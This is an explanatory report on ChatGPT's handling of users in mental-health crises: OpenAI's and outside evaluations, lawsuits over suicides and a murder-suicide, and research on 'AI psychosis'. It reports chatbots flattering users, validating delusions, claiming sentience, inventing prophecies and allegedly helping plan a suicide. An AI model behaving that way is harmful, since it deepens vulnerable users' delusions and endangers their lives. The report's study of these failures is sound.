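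In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT takes the fear seriously but says that no aircraft or outside force can do this. It then offers a grounding exercise and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted person.

In another example, a user likes talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT encourages them to connect with others, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier or better. Platformer pointed out that this question invites the user to compliment the chatbot and keep talking, even though the response is meant to reduce their dependence on it.

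### Three tests of the October update

OpenAI had updated GPT-5 on 3 October. To test the new version, it examined real conversations with users, ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and asked psychiatrists and psychologists from its physician network to rate responses.

| | Production traffic | Automated tests | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-4o |
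| Measure | Responses that fell short of the taxonomy | Compliance rate | Undesired responses |
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% fewer | 27% to 92% | 39% fewer (677 rated) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 77% to 91% | 52% fewer (630 rated) |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 50% to 97% | 42% fewer (507 rated) |

The production figures are the closest to what users experienced, but OpenAI gave only the relative drop. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The figures also depend on first identifying the relevant conversations, which is difficult for the reasons described above. The suicide figure reflects new safeguards as well as the new model.

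The automated tests have the most dramatic results, partly because of how OpenAI chose the test cases. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI selected cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. The August model was bound to score badly on such a test, and a successor that made different mistakes would look better even if it made just as many. OpenAI warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

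AI models graded these tests. The tests in the addendum checked whether a response avoided content that OpenAI's policies disallow. This is a lower standard than the word "compliance" suggests, because a response can meet it and still do little to help a person in crisis. The addendum's scores for mental health (27.3% and 92.6%) and emotional reliance (50.7% and 97.6%) match those in the announcement, so the two documents appear to describe the same tests.

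The clinicians' ratings are the most informative about quality, because the raters had relevant training, and they are also the least favorable to the new model. OpenAI again published no absolute rates. If GPT-4o had given an undesired response in half of these conversations, the new model would still have done so in about 30%. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose at random. Another psychiatrist might therefore have accepted some of the new model's "undesired" answers, and might equally have rejected some that were accepted.

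These results can't be merged into one improvement figure because the conversations, graders and standards all differed. For psychosis and mania, failures fell by 89% in the automated test, from 73% to 8%, but by 65% in production traffic. Combining that 65% with the cut of at least 25% that OpenAI had reported for the first GPT-5 over GPT-4o would imply that the October model was at least 74% better than GPT-4o, but the clinicians found an improvement of 39%. The "65-80%" in OpenAI's summary describes only production traffic since August.

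OpenAI also reported that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations. It had admitted in August that its safeguards could weaken in such conversations. The results it illustrated came from users asking for instructions for suicide or self-harm. This danger is important but fairly easy to recognise, since the user says outright what they want.

### Tests by outside researchers

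Symptoms that emerge gradually are harder to detect. The Stanford lab and Common Sense Media, which had found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o in October, tested this in a wider comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, published in November as Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). Testers used teenage accounts where these existed, with parental controls on for ChatGPT. They worked through scenarios on 13 mental health conditions, some as single messages and some as long conversations. Psychiatrists had based the scenarios on their experience with patients.

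In short exchanges, all four chatbots handled explicit statements about suicide much better than earlier versions had. In long conversations, they missed warning signs spread over several messages, which the testers called "breadcrumbs". One tester described an imagined relationship with a celebrity, including voices and paranoid beliefs. ChatGPT treated this as relationship trouble and offered grounding techniques. Claude was better at connecting scattered symptoms, but the testers considered none of the four safe and advised teenagers not to use any of them for emotional support.

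These findings don't contradict OpenAI's 95%, because the two tests involved different problems. An example conversation proves that a failure can happen, but measuring how often it happens requires larger tests.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) used 2,160 simulated crises informed by real cases and scored whether each response improved or worsened the situation. GPT-5 did best of the four models, improving the situation in an average of 86.7% of responses, including 95.4% for depression, 91.9% for suicide and 90.0% for anorexia. If the overall average weights all six subjects equally, GPT-5 averaged about 81% on the other three, which were addiction, homicide and psychosis. The models as a group also did worst on those three. The study suggests that developers had trained the models more thoroughly on crises with an established clinical protocol.

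Results from January 2026 were much worse. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) repeated earlier safety tests on three versions of GPT-5 and on Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support.

| Share of harmful responses | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.4% | 12.0% | 44.0% | 29.0% |
| Eating disorders | 8.4% | 18.0% | 58.0% | 54.0% |
| Substance abuse | 9.9% | 31.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% |

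The study also draws on 20,000 real conversations, which researchers can rarely get without help from the company that runs the chatbot. The comparison with Ash calls for some caution. This matters less for the comparison between OpenAI's own models, where both newer versions did worse than GPT-5 on all three subjects. But the rates depend heavily on the prompts. On another set of 30 questions about suicide, GPT-5 never directly answered the six most dangerous, GPT-5.2 almost never did, and GPT-5.1 did 13.67% of the time.

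### OpenAI's scores for later models

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) on 12 November, about two weeks after the announcement. It reported that GPT-5.1 Instant, the faster chat version, scored slightly worse than the October model on mental health and emotional reliance, but better than the August model. An A/B test on real users also suggested a decline on emotional reliance, but undesired responses are so rare that the result was statistically weak.

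OpenAI later moved to tests in which an AI model plays a difficult user and adapts to each reply. These tests score every response in the conversation instead of just the last. The table gives the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policies. The figures for the Instant models come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), and the rest come from its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

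| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

Mental health scores fell sharply with GPT-5.5 Thinking and recovered with GPT-5.6 Sol, but self-harm scores did not recover. About one in seven of Sol's responses in the self-harm conversations broke the rules, compared with about one in 43 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI designed the conversations to provoke failures, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower. But both models were given the same test, so the decline is still hard to dismiss.

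OpenAI now forecasts how often a new model will produce disallowed content in ordinary use. It takes past conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply and labels the results automatically. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted that 0.02% of replies would contain disallowed mental health content, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5. The October announcement gave no absolute rate of this kind. The 0.02% figure is higher than the 0.01% of messages that OpenAI had said showed signs of psychosis or mania, though the forecast probably covers a wider range of conversations, including those about isolated delusions. OpenAI also cautions that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

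OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra matched or beat Sol on every safety test. Astra improved significantly on new self-harm conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent, similar to those the chatbots had handled badly in the Stanford comparison. It also did better than Sol on tests for users under 18, including tests on self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance.

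That month OpenAI also released MentalHealthBench, a test that outsiders can run. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), and it covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. It joins VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. To validate VERA-MH, six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 (*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, 2026). Outsiders can use such tests to check OpenAI's claims about how its models respond, but not its estimates of how many users are in distress.

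## Lawsuits and the debate on "AI psychosis", 2025 to 2026

In 2025, courts and psychiatrists both took up the question of whether ChatGPT's answers had made anyone ill or led to a death, which tests of the answers can't show. Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether a product can cause a certain kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it did so in one person's case. By early December 2026, it appears that no court had ruled on either for ChatGPT and that none of the cases described here had reached a verdict or settlement. Clinical research had made it more plausible that ChatGPT can cause such harm, but had not proved it.

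### Adam Raine

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in the spring of 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that he began using ChatGPT for homework, came to treat it as a confidant, and grew isolated from his family as a result. They say ChatGPT was discussing methods of suicide with him by January and helping him plan his death by April. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. The parents also argue that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations because it blocks requests for copyrighted material.

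OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company wrote that the full chat history shows the death was "not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI said he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, he also told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. The company also blamed misuse, and TechSpot notes that its terms forbid users from asking for advice about suicide or self-harm.

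OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint had quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, keeping them from the public. In December it reported that the family wanted only part of the transcripts to stay sealed.

The two sides' numbers could both be right, because ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and still given dangerous answers elsewhere in the same conversations. This would fit OpenAI's admission that its safeguards weaken in long chats. The order of the messages would reveal more than the totals, because it could show whether Adam's plans became firmer after particular replies.

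His earlier suicidal thoughts are evidence that ChatGPT did not start the problem, but they don't show that it made no difference. Under California law, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's product or conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, not that it was the sole cause.

The misuse defence looks weaker, because manufacturers usually remain responsible for misuse they could have foreseen, and OpenAI had been training its models to respond to suicidal users since early 2023.

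### Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg

In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, according to the police account in Fortune (2025). Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California state court on 11 December. Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI separately in federal court later that month.

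Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that both estates blame ChatGPT for feeding Soelberg's delusions. Soelberg's estate alleges that over hundreds of hours ChatGPT told him that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. It says the chatbot finally convinced him that his mother wanted him dead. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT accepted "every seed" of his delusional thinking and built it into a world with him at the centre. Its complaint draws on conversations that Soelberg chose to post on social media, which may not be typical of the rest.

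In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the suit because the state case covered the same ground. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Without deciding whether the allegations were true, he found that the state case might not resolve the federal one, because whether GPT-4o caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide that way.

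The difference also matters for warnings. Adams's son was the one using ChatGPT, so an on-screen warning would have reached only him, and he may have been in no state to heed it.

Soelberg's estate concedes that he was "more than ready to believe" what ChatGPT told him. That does not necessarily defeat its claim, since a defendant can be liable for harming an unusually vulnerable person. But it makes the claim harder to prove, because a jury would have to judge what a man already prone to paranoia would have done without the chatbot.

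### Design defect, failure to warn and the product question

Most of the private suits rely on product liability, the law that makes companies pay for injuries caused by defective products. Under strict liability, a plaintiff has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

California courts can find a **design defect** if a product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. The plaintiffs point to ChatGPT's sycophancy, its humanlike manner, its memory of intimate details and the way it prolongs conversations. **Failure to warn** means the company knew, or should have known, of a danger and did not tell users. The plaintiffs also allege negligence, which does require proof of carelessness.

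Plaintiffs have to show that the alleged defect caused the harm, which is harder than showing that ChatGPT in general did. If the alleged defect is sycophancy, they have to argue that a less flattering chatbot would probably have led to a different outcome. OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 update may help them show that a less flattering version was feasible, though not that it would have prevented the harm.

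Strict liability normally applies to products and not to services. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filings in the California cases, which include the Adams suit, call ChatGPT a "software-based service". Earlier rulings point both ways:

- In 2023 a California court dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta because it considered Facebook closer to a service.
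- The same year, a federal court in California decided to examine social media features one by one instead of classifying whole platforms.
- In 2025 a federal court in Florida treated the chatbot of another company, Character.AI, as a product for claims about specific design features. It was also not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

The Florida decision is the most favourable to the plaintiffs, but it came at an early stage and doesn't bind California's courts. OpenAI could also invoke Section 230, a US law that shields online services from many claims over content supplied by others. The law fits ChatGPT less well than a social network, because OpenAI's own model generates the replies.

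Engineers didn't program ChatGPT's individual sentences, so no line of code explains why it gave a particular answer. This may make a defect difficult to prove, but plaintiffs can examine decisions that people made, such as which reward signals to use and which version to release.

### The coordinated cases

On 6 November 2025 two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. The Tech Justice Law Project says the survivors developed delusional disorders that led to harms including involuntary commitment, debt and damaged reputations.

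The lawyers asked for one judge to manage these suits together with Raine. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and Adams's estate opposed it, probably in part because coordination paused every case until a new judge was assigned. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists 12 cases and leaves out a thirteenth because the court had not received proof of proper notice. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) instead counted an "initial batch" of 10 in March.

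The proceeding is called ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. Coordination lets the parties share documents and witness interviews and argue common legal points once. It doesn't merge the cases, so each plaintiff still has to prove specific causation.

On 4 August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four co-lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee to lead the plaintiffs' side. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he warned he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from 1 December, says the families are still learning whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

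### Newer private suits

The newer suits differ a lot in how they describe the user's mental health before ChatGPT. One plaintiff, who has bipolar disorder, says he already had intense delusions when he shared them with the chatbot, and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged a suicide attempt (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Tech Justice Law (2026) says Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide, had no history of mental health problems. His family alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The group says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

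If that account is right, the Habib case is stronger evidence than most cases against the objection about prior illness. But investigators can miss a cause, particularly in a teenager who hid his distress.

Other suits concern a drug overdose and two shootings. The parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, claim that GPT-4o acted as his "drug coach" (Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026)). Families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven federal suits in April 2026. They claim that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but did not alert the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT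 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could not have known in the Tumbler Ridge case if it did flag the shooter's account.

### The states' suits

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these states' complaints share lawyers and long identical passages.

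The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to make people dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state may be able to prove that OpenAI misled the public without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so these cases could end in penalties without resolving the families' central question of causation.

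OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders. It wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer article.

Texas followed on 23 October, also naming Altman as a defendant. Klibanoff (2026) notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Altman is a leading competitor of Elon Musk, who was backing Attorney General Ken Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. Seven of the eight states that sued on 14 October also have Republican attorneys general. Political motives may explain who sued and when, but they don't affect whether the claims are true.

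### Where the idea of "AI psychosis" came from

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It can involve hallucinations, disordered thinking and delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite contrary evidence. "AI psychosis" is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for delusions or psychotic episodes that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use.

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in 2023 titled *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?* He had no cases at the time, but he reasoned that talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person, even though the user knows it isn't one, and that this contradiction might fuel delusions in people already prone to them. He added that the technology's obscure workings leave plenty of room for suspicion. In 2025, after hearing from users and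 worried relatives, he wrote a second editorial calling for systematic research.

Later explanations put more weight on sycophancy. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány et al., 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a user mentions a strange idea and the chatbot agrees. The user becomes more confident and states the idea more strongly, and the next reply builds on that. Friends might interrupt the loop by disagreeing, but someone who spends all day with a chatbot hears less from them.

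This could happen quickly. Suppose someone gives an idea a 10% chance of being true and thinks ChatGPT is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Each agreement then doubles the odds, which start at 1 to 9 and reach 32 to 9, or 78%, after five agreements. After ten, the person is 99% sure. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was true, its replies were not evidence, and the person's estimate should have stayed at 10%.

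*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al., 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether telling users that chatbots flatter would prevent delusional spirals. The simulated users updated their beliefs perfectly rationally, yet some still became confident in false beliefs, even when they knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and even when it never stated a falsehood, since it could still select which truths to mention. The result shows that such spirals are possible in principle, but not how often they happen to real people.

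### Two objections

Some psychiatrists think the label is too broad. James MacCabe of King's College London told Wired in 2025 that the reported cases mostly involve delusions without the other symptoms of psychosis, and that "AI delusional disorder" would be a better name.

Even that may cover too much. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes Micky Small, a screenwriter who was spending more than ten hours a day with ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. It told her that she had lived many lives and would meet her soulmate at a beach on 27 April. When nobody came, it named a bookstore and a time in May. Nobody came there either, and Small stopped believing it. She was badly misled and deeply hurt, but she had questioned the chatbot throughout, and people with delusions typically don't give up a belief when the evidence goes against it.

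The plaintiffs' lawyers use the term loosely as well. Their petition to the San Francisco Superior Court lists "AI-related delusional disorder" among the harms in all eight original cases, including Raine, where the reported allegations are about suicide and isolation. The petition also asserts that chatbots can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users, which is one side's claim in a lawsuit, not a clinical finding.

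The other objection is that illness may lead to heavy use, rather than the reverse. The MIT trial couldn't rule out the same possibility for loneliness. Someone entering a manic episode often sleeps little, talks a lot and has grand ideas. A chatbot is still available to that person at 3 a.m., so heavy use could be an early symptom. Paranoid people may also prefer a chatbot to other people.

These explanations can both be partly right. Illness might lead someone to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT might then make the illness worse.

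### What the clinical evidence can show

The case report *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot validated and encouraged the belief. She recovered after hospital treatment with antipsychotic medication, then relapsed three months later.

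Before the relapse, she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted prescription stimulants and continued her intensive chatbot use. Lack of sleep had preceded the first episode. Any of these could have contributed, so the report can't isolate the chatbot's effect. It does show that a first psychotic episode can occur during heavy chatbot use in someone without a known history of psychosis.

Østergaard's group searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients in one Danish region for mentions of chatbots (Olsen and colleagues, *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, 2026). They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health, including by reinforcing delusions.

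That is about 0.07% of the patients, the same percentage as OpenAI's estimate of weekly users with signs of psychosis or mania. The match is a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things in different populations. The Danish figure probably understates the harm, since a case appears only if the patient mentioned a chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. The study also can't show whether chatbots caused the delusions noted in the records, because it had no comparable group of patients who didn't use chatbots.

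Chat logs show what was said and in what order, which medical notes rarely do. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations.

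These logs are good evidence that chatbots took an active part in the spirals. But the researchers selected people who had been harmed. Without logs from similar people who were not harmed, it isn't possible to tell how unusual the chatbots' behaviour was, or whether the long conversations caused the delusions or resulted from them.

**Simulations** give researchers control that the other methods lack, because every model can receive the same script, so differences between replies come from the models and not from the users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 messages each, in which a fictional user became steadily more delusional. The models offered a safety intervention in only about 37% of the turns where one was called for, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never offered one. Because no real users are involved,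 such tests can show that a chatbot will reinforce a delusion but not how that affects a person.

It would be unethical to assign people to a chatbot designed to make them delusional, but OpenAI may already have data close to what such an experiment would produce. If its A/B test of the sycophantic April 2025 update assigned users at random, the groups should have contained similar shares of vulnerable people. OpenAI could then compare how many people in each group later showed signs of mania or psychosis.

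Detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.10% would take roughly 150,000 users in each group, even with a perfect detector. A short test might also miss delusions that take weeks to develop. OpenAI has not said how many people were in the test. Lawyers in the coordinated cases could ask for the data during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence.
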